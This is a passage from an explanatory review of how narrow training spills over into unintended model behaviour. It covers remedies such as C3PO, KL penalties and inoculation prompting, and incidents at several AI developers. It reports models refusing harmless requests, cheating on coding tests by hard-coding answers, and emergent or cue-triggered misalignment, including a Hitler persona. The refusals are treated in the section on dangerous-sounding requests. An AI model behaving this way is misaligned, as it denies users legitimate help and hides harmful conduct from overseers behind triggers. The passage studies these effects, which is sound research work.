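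Forgetting is only one kind of off-target change, though. A model could keep its science and mathematics scores and still become more power-seeking. Hunter and colleagues measured traits and found that the ratio of off-target to on-target change was between 0.20 and 0.31 for both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning had no clear advantage by this measure. The two methods did change different traits, as the correlation of 0.42 between their effects indicates.

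Emergent misalignment also occurs under reinforcement learning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reasoning models rewarded for incorrect answers on narrow datasets then misbehaved in many other areas. A reward is a single number, so these models had no written examples of bad character to imitate. The paper's explanation is that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

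The effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also received safety training, but this was not so in that paper's fine-tuning experiments. A plausible reason, which its researchers also suggest, is that on-policy training depends more on the model's initial behaviour, since it can only reward answers the model produces. The Pangolin control is an extreme example, because it never produced German and so never learned to use it. Before using reinforcement learning, the shop's manager could sample many replies from her assistant and look for rare ones that are already too accommodating, such as an offer of a refund the shop doesn't give. If customers' ratings served as the reward, those replies would be the most likely to become more common with training.

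## Attempts to confine a behaviour to its context

Remedies for spillover also provide evidence about its causes. Suppose the shop's manager adds ordinary requests for directions to her training data, and the assistant stops offering discounts to people who ask the way. The model must then have had enough capacity for the narrow rule, but nothing in her original data favoured that rule over a broader one. The remedies below change the model's training, whereas the three-step method, the selectivity prompts and the subtracted bias left its parameters unchanged.

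### Training on both sides of the line

Stephan and colleagues made an early attempt to train a model on an instruction together with its scope. They used 100 pieces of feedback that apply only in some situations. They wrote half of these themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Their method, C3PO, turns each piece into training data. GPT-4 lists kinds of request that the feedback might concern, then writes requests of each kind, including some to which the feedback applies and some similar ones to which it doesn't. Unrelated requests come from a public collection of instructions. Mistral-7B, the model they trained, answers every request without seeing the feedback, then revises its answers to follow the feedback where it applies.

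The training minimises a loss with three terms:

loss = L_prefer(in scope) + λ₁ L_keep(unrelated) + λ₂ L_keep(near scope)

The first term teaches the model to prefer its revised answers. For a revised answer y⁺ and the original answer y⁻ to the same request,

L_prefer = −ln σ( ln[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − ln[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

Here π₀ is the probability the model assigned to an answer before training, π is the probability it assigns now, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Training on this term alone is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

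The other two terms penalise changes to the model's behaviour out of scope. Each is the average of −ln π(y), where y is the model's original answer, so the loss rises if the model becomes less likely to give that answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these terms contribute to the loss.

Stephan and colleagues compared C3PO with putting the feedback in the prompt and with distillation, which trains the model to imitate its own revised answers. A judge, usually GPT-4, scored each answer from −1 to 1 according to whether it followed the feedback better or worse than the original model's answer. For prompts where the feedback did not apply, they averaged the absolute values of the scores, because a change in either direction is unwanted.

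| Method | Adherence in scope | Change out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Distillation with out-of-scope examples | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Compared with plain prompting, C3PO lowers adherence by about a sixth and removes 70% of the out-of-scope change. The paper's abstract gives the latter reduction as 30%, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. Some of the remaining out-of-scope change (0.150) may be noise, since it is an average of absolute values.

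The result for DPO alone supports the simplicity account. When trained without out-of-scope examples, the model changed its behaviour on out-of-scope requests as much as it did with the feedback in its prompt. The same model learned a much narrower rule when those examples were included, so its size (7 billion parameters) was not the main obstacle. However, GPT-4 decided which requests were near-scope, so the experiment doesn't show that Mistral-7B could have found the boundary by itself.

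The prompting results suggest that the model couldn't judge relevance well. The plain prompt already told it to apply the feedback only where relevant. Asking it to reason about relevance first lowered both scores by about the same amount, which looks like a change in response bias with little gain in discrimination. Two sentences about selectivity had worked far better on Gemini 3 Pro. The capacity hypothesis predicts this difference, but the two models differ in much besides size, and the tests were also different.

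The researchers also trained separate sets of added parameters for two pieces of feedback and then summed them. Across ten pairs, the model followed the feedback almost as well as before, and its behaviour changed no more or less where the feedback didn't apply. If this holds for more rules, the manager could train the discount rule and a rule about formal language separately.

### When out-of-scope examples are scarce

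C3PO can generate out-of-scope examples because the feedback describes the situations it applies to. A developer who doesn't know where a trained habit will appear has no such description. In *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision*, Clarke (2025) argues that a satisfactory remedy should therefore work without examples of every situation. Clarke reports that fine-tuning on a limited set of good examples doesn't prevent spillover, and that several other methods, including a new one called Steering Weights, do better.

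Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven methods on a similar problem. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harmful behaviour to medicine, using about 300 examples of good answers on other subjects. When they mixed these into the training data, the model learned the examples but still misbehaved outside medicine. Weighting the examples heavily enough to prevent this made the model worse at the task it was supposed to learn.

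A penalty on changes in the model's predictions gave the best trade-off:

loss = L(task) + β × average KL(π‖π₀) over the good examples

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model would choose "yes" 90% of the time and the fine-tuned model chooses it half the time, KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. KL is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalises a change, and a higher β still reduces performance on the task to some extent.

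Stephan and colleagues had tried a similar penalty in place of C3PO's protective terms and found that it substantially reduced adherence. The results probably differ because the out-of-scope answers came from different sources. In C3PO the model generated them itself, so training it to imitate them already preserved its behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues took theirs from another source, and they suggest that imitation taught the model that dataset's patterns, while the penalty kept its predictions close to its earlier ones.

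Another of the seven methods, gradient projection, acts directly on gradient overlap. If g_T is the gradient for the task and g_A the gradient for the good examples, each training step uses

g_T − (g_T · g_A / |g_A|²) g_A

To a first approximation, this removes the part of the step that would change the loss on the good examples. It also slows learning of the task, multiplying progress per step by 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. The task keeps 91% of its progress when the cosine is 0.3, but only 19% when it is 0.9. As with the narrow parameter change in the simplicity account, the drawback is greatest for near-scope situations.

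Protection also weakened when the corrective examples were less like the problems being tested. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model learned to agree with users who were wrong, more so in other mathematics than in questions about capital cities or medicine. Only examples of correcting users on greatest common divisor problems stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers to those problems; examples about capital cities did not.

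A toy task gave a similar result. A 2-billion-parameter model learned to colour points on a plane according to a rule and a trigger word. The researchers then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, and accuracy for all other categories fell from 100% to zero. Adding one word from another category, with its correct colours, repaired little beyond that word, but adding five words from one category also improved accuracy in categories missing from the training data. The repair therefore depended on the correct examples spilling over into other categories, as one would expect from the shared-parameter account.

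### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Training on many good examples may still confine a behaviour to the wrong context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure-code data with ordinary conversations. In mixes with up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. But when a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python strings, the rates for the 90% mix rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

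A small share of ordinary conversation was evidently enough to make the models learn a condition, which again fits the simplicity account. But the condition was closer to "misbehave when the context looks like code" than to "write insecure code". That rule fit the data because none of the ordinary examples asked a harmless question in a code format.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% contained fish and a poisonous ingredient and 80% were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In the shop example, training on requests about opening hours might stop most stray discounts but still leave the model giving one to a customer who mentions a kettle in passing.

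Training on good examples afterwards worked better but did not remove the misalignment entirely. After 10,000 such examples, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format, about ten times the rate without that format.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes it when people use the model. The method needs no out-of-scope examples. The shop's manager could tell the model in every training conversation that it is a pushover, hoping it would learn the staff's manners without becoming a pushover. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method separately and both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*.

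Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts when training on insecure code greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour that usually follows such training, and the models still wrote insecure code.

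Wichers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on programming solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test. The model learned less of this cheating when the training prompts included an instruction to cheat. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example contained a cheat. It could still learn from the examples how to write code in the right form. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

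Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. A smaller push changes the parameters less and so should cause less spillover.

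In one test, researchers first trained a model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". Further training on German answers made the model speak German as Bob too, unless the prompts for those answers said "You are Alice". This instruction didn't help without the first stage, so it worked only when the model had already learned to associate Alice with German.

The method's success with broad misbehaviour also fits the persona account, under which giving bad answers on request is not evidence of bad character. The method even worked when models were trained on unusual but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

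Another of Tan and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain through character. They trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was instructed to love owls. This raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. An instruction to hate owls prevented the increase but an instruction to love birds did not, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude.

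Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually inoculated better if they brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. But in the cheating experiment with the base model, the instructions worked even though none of them brought out any cheating beforehand. The model may have learned to connect the instruction with cheating early in training. If so, the effect would need an explanation other than the cheating being unsurprising at the start.

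Inoculation can also weaken the wanted trait. When Tan and colleagues inoculated a smaller Qwen model against Spanish, it gave capitalised English in 75% of answers if the test prompt told it to be a helpful assistant and to be concise, but in only 35% if the prompt left out the instruction to be concise. Small changes in the training instruction also mattered. Wichers and colleagues reduced sycophancy with "Behave as if the above solution is correct", but much less with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In two of six models, inoculation made later requests for the unwanted behaviour more effective.

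### Whether inoculation only ties the habit to a prompt

How well inoculation works depends on the meaning of the instruction. An inoculated model may have learned everything in its training data, including the unwanted trait, but only for prompts that contain the training instruction. The trait would then seem to disappear when the developer removes the instruction, and any fixed sentence might work. Wichers and colleagues tested this with unrelated instructions, such as not writing any code in C#, which worked much worse. Tan and colleagues similarly found that a prompt worded much like an effective one, but without any mention of errors in the code, did not inoculate.

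A further test is to rephrase the request in thousands of ways, which should weaken any tie to one fixed sentence while still asking for the trait. In Qwen2.5 models trained to answer playfully and in French, a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. Rephrased requests restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness, so the original suppression came partly from a tie to the exact prompt and partly from real inoculation.

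For broad misbehaviour after training on bad medical advice, insecure code or cheating, however, rephrasing removed most or all of the benefit. This doesn't prove that the benefit came only from the fixed wording, because the model may also take longer to learn which instruction goes with the unwanted trait when the requests vary. A separate problem arises when an instruction asks for exactly what the training examples contain and the model already complies. The model then has little left to learn, and the wanted behaviour is lost along with the unwanted one.

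Dubiński and colleagues tested what inoculated models had retained by restoring instructions at test time. They reused the harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt. Without inoculation, the model had called itself Hitler in 31% of answers. The inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time when the training instruction was restored.

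Other instructions also brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect varied between training runs, from 0% to 90% for the request to be funny. A different inoculation instruction, about well-known people of the twentieth century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar instructions brought it back.

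In an earlier control experiment, models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes had seemed unaffected. But when Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the standard questions in a similar teaching request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 had still learned the misbehaviour, but the innocent explanation for the code had confined it to similar requests.

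Training a model on its own answers sometimes helped confine a behaviour to its context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that instructed it to do so. With the same instruction at test time, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. When GPT-4.1 had been trained on its own answers, similar or opposite instructions had no effect. For Qwen3-32B, training on its own answers made no substantial difference, so developers can't rely on this method for every model.

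### Shared features and hidden states

An instruction against unexpected characters means the opposite of the one in training but shares most of its words. The piggyback hypothesis, proposed in June 2026, is that a trained behaviour spreads from one domain to another through input features that both share. It would explain this kind of case, and the Python format and the fishing trip also fit it.

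The hypothesis resembles the shared-parameter account but suggests a more specific remedy, which is to find the shared features and stop the model from relying on them. But removing a feature that marks the real scope would also reduce adherence. If every complaint in the shop's training data begins with an order number, the manager would want the model to ignore the number but not the word "broken".

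Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Tan and colleagues mention as an alternative to inoculation, intervenes on hidden states during training. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, ablation replaces a hidden state h with

h − (h · v)v

Training can then no longer reduce its loss by using the concept in that state. If v stands for "pushover", for example, the model has to learn the discount rule from whatever else distinguishes the conversations. If such a remedy stopped the model from agreeing to refunds but preserved discounts for complaints, the result would support the persona account, since the two behaviours would have depended on different features.

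The developer has to identify the unwanted concept first, and removing it may also weaken wanted features that overlap with it. If the direction for "generous to people with complaints" has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for "pushover", ablating the second shortens the first by a fifth. At a cosine of 0.9, the first loses more than half its length, and the model may then learn too little of the discount rule to be useful.

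## Spillover in released systems

Companies that release language models sometimes explain publicly why a model behaved oddly, and several of these explanations describe spillover. They show that spillover happens at full scale in the largest developers' products, but not how common it is, because users report the most striking mistakes and developers choose which ones to explain. These explanations are also weak evidence about causes, since usually only the developer has seen the prompt or the training data.

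### Instructions in Grok and Claude

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising South African politics in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. Grok answered the question and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers.

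xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, so the route was an instruction. According to its statement, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". If the instruction was about how to answer questions on that topic, the baseball reply was a misapplication. If it told Grok to bring the topic up wherever possible, Grok was following it correctly, and the fault lay with whoever wrote it. The statement doesn't give the wording, so we can't tell. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, as SpaceDaily reports, but this fits both readings, and a model's account of its own instructions isn't reliable anyway.

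xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, according to IT-Online. This should help outsiders with later cases, because they could test a suspicious line by running the model with and without it.

Forceful wording can also make a model apply an instruction too widely. Older Claude models often failed to use tools (programs a model can call, such as a web search) when they should have, so developers wrote instructions like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting best practices* warns that such prompts may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use tools too often, because these models respond more strongly to the system prompt. Anthropic recommends plain wording such as "Use this tool when..." and advises against "If in doubt, use [tool]".

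Signal detection theory shows how an instruction that helped one model can harm the next. Suppose both models have a d′ of 2, and the forceful wording lowers the criterion, c, by 1 in each.

| | c | Uses the tool when needed | Uses the tool when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, plain wording | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Older model, forceful wording | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Newer model, plain wording | 0 | 84% | 16% |
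| Newer model, forceful wording | −1 | 98% | 50% |

The newer model is just as good at recognizing when it needs the tool, but the old wording corrects for an underuse that the newer model no longer shows. If the newer model also responds more strongly to the prompt, its criterion would fall by more than 1 and the overuse would be worse.

Anthropic gives similar advice about other habits. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work without being told, so old instructions to verify everything make it check too much. Claude Fable 5.1 already uses little formatting, and an instruction against heavy formatting may remove headings and lists that the content needs. The changes don't all go in one direction, and Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* notes that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 did. Developers therefore have to retest old prompts on each new model.

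Deleting instructions may be the simplest remedy. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, for models such as Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations might miss other losses, but an instruction that no longer helps can still do harm where it wasn't meant to apply.

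The prompting guide also advises developers to give the reason for an instruction. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", a developer can explain that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can also infer something about the instruction's scope from the reason, which wouldn't apply to a printed letter. Similarly, the shop's manager could write that the discount is meant to make up for faulty goods, which would settle the case of the man who walked round the block because of the shop's bad map. Anthropic publishes no rates for these effects, so its guide is evidence of little more than that they are common enough to warn customers about.

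### ChatGPT's memory

In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to information from all of a user's past chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes uploading a photo of his dog and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume and a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives, which he had not mentioned in his request. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before.

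The memory is the most likely source of the name, although ChatGPT may have invented its explanation. Willison cites Johann Rehberger's finding that ChatGPT keeps a detailed summary of a user's earlier conversations and inserts it into every new chat. Willison got ChatGPT to print his summary, which included the town and his fondness for pelicans. He had never asked for either to influence his pictures. This is a looser form of the stored-preference route, because the system had inferred most of the notes from conversations about other things.

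ChatGPT's memory also spoiled one of Willison's experiments. He had asked it to guess where an ambiguous photo was taken, then realised that it could be drawing on his home town from earlier chats, and had to start again. A user who wants to identify a place might be glad of that help. It was out of scope here only because Willison was testing what the model could infer from the photo alone, and nothing in his request indicated this.

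In August 2025, OpenAI added a setting Willison had asked for, which limits a ChatGPT project to memories from its own conversations and keeps those memories out of chats outside the project (Willison, 2025, *ChatGPT release notes*). Like the separate contexts in the three-step method for surrogate goals, this works because a model can't misapply information it doesn't receive. But the user has to sort conversations into projects and loses any outside memories that would have been useful.

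OpenAI's tests of memory seem to focus on adherence. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduces its 2026 memory system, lists three aims: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current. One test is whether a vegetarian who asks for meal suggestions gets vegetarian ones. A model could pass that test and still mention the diet in the user's job application. OpenAI may have other tests it doesn't describe, but the stated aims don't include leaving a true and current memory out of an unrelated answer.

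Users can now specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. They can also mark an item "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to it, according to an OpenAI help page. OpenAI also warns there that the sources shown below an answer may not include everything that shaped it, so a user who suspects that a memory has intruded can't always confirm it. Willison's account is one user's experience, and the BenchPreS results on formal letters are much better evidence of how often models misapply stored information.

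### Trained habits in Gemini and ChatGPT

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. MobileSyrup reports that users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers had received racially diverse groups, and that pictures of the US Founding Fathers had included people who weren't white.

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", including requests for a specific type of person and requests set in a particular historical context.

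The simplicity account would predict this if none of the tuning examples called for a narrow range. It is probably a trained habit, but "tuning" could also cover instructions that the app added to users' requests, and Raghavan doesn't specify. He also doesn't discuss whether the system could recognise a historical request, which we would need to know to choose between the capacity hypothesis and its rival.

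OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a much more detailed account of a trained habit. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, with the models using the creatures in metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with the setting as without it.

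The cause was a reinforcement learning reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward was higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for answers to the same problem that didn't. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt.

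The same proportional rise can mean very different absolute changes. If mentions tripled in both conditions, they might go from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. Both are a rise of 1.1 in log-probability. The share that spilled over, in the gradient formula, was thus close to 1, even though the model still mentioned goblins far more often where OpenAI had rewarded them. The rise also looks like a change in response bias, since the model became more likely to mention goblins in both conditions and the gap between them in log-probability stayed about the same.

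OpenAI says the habit can also spread through fine-tuning data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples. An answer written in the Nerdy style may teach a later model to mention goblins even without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned them. OpenAI doesn't report training a version without those examples, so this part of the explanation is plausible but untested.

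OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. It had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, so it added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". An instruction this strict could cause problems for somebody programming a game about goblins. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the lines about goblins, so anybody can compare its behavior with and without them.

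### Searching for accidental triggers

OpenAI took months to trace the goblins to their cause, and an outsider could not have seen the rewards. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents one tool that finds misplaced behaviour in a released model from the outside, and another that traces it to training data where the data are public. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers assemble its data from separate collections, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in a collection share some incidental feature, such as formal vocabulary, the model may learn to respond to that feature. The paper mostly covers useful behaviours that appear in the wrong place, whereas research on emergent misalignment concerns how bad behaviour spreads.

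The first tool, SURF, starts from a description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of features that a prompt might have. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. The tested model answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each feature by the total score of the saved prompts that contain it. Suppose three saved prompts score 90, 80 and 40. If only the first two ask for a yes-or-no answer and only the third is about physics, those features get weights of 170 and 40, so the next round uses the yes-or-no feature about four times as often. Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 such searches at once, for up to 20 rounds.

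They kept 75 results for each model and fault. The table gives the percentage that really showed the fault.

| Fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
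| Contradicting a user who is right | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Needless mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

The search looks for the worst prompts it can find, so these figures aren't rates for ordinary use. A figure of 100 means the search easily found 75 prompts that cause the fault. The comparison may also be unfair to Tülu 3, since the list of features came from that model's training data.

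When a parent wrote to Claude Opus 4.5 about accidentally locking their son in his room, the model mistook the message for an amusing riddle whose answer was a donkey. GPT-5.1 turned a list of ordinary suggestions, such as going for a walk if it's sunny, into a computer program. Murray and colleagues suspect that the repeated "if" triggered this, but they can't check without OpenAI's data.

The faults persisted across different wordings and repeated sampling. The researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. In most searches, the model still made the mistake in a double-digit percentage of its answers on average.

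Individual triggers can depend on exact wording, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes answers "No" to a correct sum and then gives the same sum as the right answer. It did this in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and in none of "2+5=7?". It also answered "No" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers found no pattern in the wordings that triggered this error.

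Most of these tests used models without a system prompt. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the faults became much rarer but didn't disappear. The detailed guidance in those prompts may have helped, and so may their length. In a test on Tülu 3, putting almost any earlier exchange before the question reduced an unwanted habit, even when the exchange was an example of that habit. Users of the finished products therefore probably see fewer of these faults than the table suggests.

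### Tracing the triggers to training data

The research institute Ai2 built the assistant Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 and released all of the assistant's training data, which allowed Murray and colleagues to use their second tool, TURF. TURF relies on a language model's short descriptions of every prompt and answer in about 940,000 fine-tuning examples. One judge model describes the features of a faulty answer without being told what is wrong with it, and a second judge picks out the features responsible for the fault. TURF then finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers most similar to those features and counts which features their prompts have in common. The suspected trigger is the feature with the highest count among those in the prompt that produced the faulty answer.

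Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt merely used formal language. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts with elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one collection of coding problems.

A small set of training examples can cause spillover. Ai2 used only 220 examples to teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 had made it, but the model sometimes claimed that Ai2 had also made other companies' models.

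Accidental triggers can also distort test scores. In one mathematics collection, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics collections. In the same collection, 65% of the answers use an algebra program that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used this program 50% more often. It had to invent the program's results, and its accuracy fell.

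Because these counts show only a correlation, Murray and colleagues also retrained the model on altered data. About 250 of the original examples reject a false claim in a question about an invention, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected true claims in this format, for example denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the false claims from training made this mistake less common, as did adding questions with true claims. In every case, the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Misapplication therefore fell while adherence stayed high, so the model became better at discriminating between true and false claims without getting larger.

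This is strong evidence that missing counterexamples caused the error, as the simplicity account predicts. The evidence is limited because the retraining covered only fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning that follows. When the researchers compared Tülu 3 before and after its later training stages, some accidental habits had become stronger and others weaker, but they generally hadn't disappeared. The researchers also found such habits in the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters.

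### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A shop's AI assistant that is prone to over-refusal may refuse to tell a customer how to kill the limescale in her kettle because of the word "kill". Raghavan wrote that the second cause of Gemini's problems was that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some very ordinary prompts as sensitive.

Murray and colleagues found refusals of this kind more easily than most other faults. For four of the six models from large developers, all 75 results were unjustified refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine PHP function for buying vouchers and called the request "extremely dangerous and likely illegal". The researchers think words in the prompt such as "invoice" and "voucher" set off the refusal. GPT-5.1 refused an educational question about the Holocaust, and Grok refused an ordinary request about a timetable.

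For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 1%, a single result, although it comes from the same developer and generation as Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Safety training therefore doesn't inevitably cause unjustified refusals. But this part of the study didn't include harmful requests, so it can't show whether Opus 4.5 is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses less.

Anthropic's prompting guide indicates that developers had run into the same problem. Some used to write the opening words of Claude's answer to get past unnecessary refusals. Newer models don't allow this, and Anthropic says clear prompting should now be enough because Claude has become much better at refusing appropriately. The guide gives no figures to support this.

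Tülu 3 again shows how such a refusal can arise. Its fine-tuning data include several examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of the iPhone 13. The model learned from these examples to refuse questions about the iPhone 13, including harmless ones, even though the phone had been on sale for years. It could have learned to withhold confidential information instead.

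## Comparisons across model size

The capacity hypothesis predicts that spillover shrinks as models grow. The ideal test would compare models that differ only in their number of parameters, but developers usually also change the training data and methods when they build a larger model. The best evidence therefore comes from several sizes of model within one family, all trained the same way. Neither Hunter and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes nor the comparison of Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 meets this standard.

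A fair comparison also needs to report how often models follow an instruction where it applies, alongside how often they misapply it. The rates should be far enough from 0% and 100% that they could rise or fall. Smilga's smallest models showed little spillover partly because they gave the same answer regardless of the prompt.

Even using the same prompt for every model can be unfair. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems, which the paper attributes to large and small models reacting differently to the same prompt. In a spillover study that uses only one wording, such a reaction could look like a difference in how well models judge scope.

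### Why misapplication can rise while discrimination improves

The formulas for d′ and c can be rearranged to give the two rates:

z(adherence) = d′/2 − c

z(misapplication) = −d′/2 − c

Misapplication therefore rises whenever c falls by more than half the gain in d′. Suppose the shop replaces a model that has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0 with a larger one whose d′ is 1.5 and c is −0.75. Adherence rises from 69% to 93%, but misapplication also rises, from 31% to 50%. The manager would see more stray discounts, although the new model is better at telling complaints from requests for directions. This could easily happen if the larger model has had more training in following instructions and is more likely to apply any instruction.

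### Discrimination in the BenchPreS models

Yoon and colleagues published adherence and misapplication rates for ten models but did not calculate d′ or c. The values below are a new calculation from their rates. For Llama-3.3 70B and Mistral 7B, the sums are

d′ (Llama) = z(0.6878) − z(0.5804) = 0.490 − 0.203 = 0.29

d′ (Mistral) = z(0.4977) − z(0.3849) = −0.006 + 0.293 = 0.29

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Adherence | Misapplication | d′ | c |
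|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 49.77% | 38.49% | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | 81.45% | 68.22% | 0.42 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 70 | 68.78% | 58.04% | 0.29 | −0.35 |
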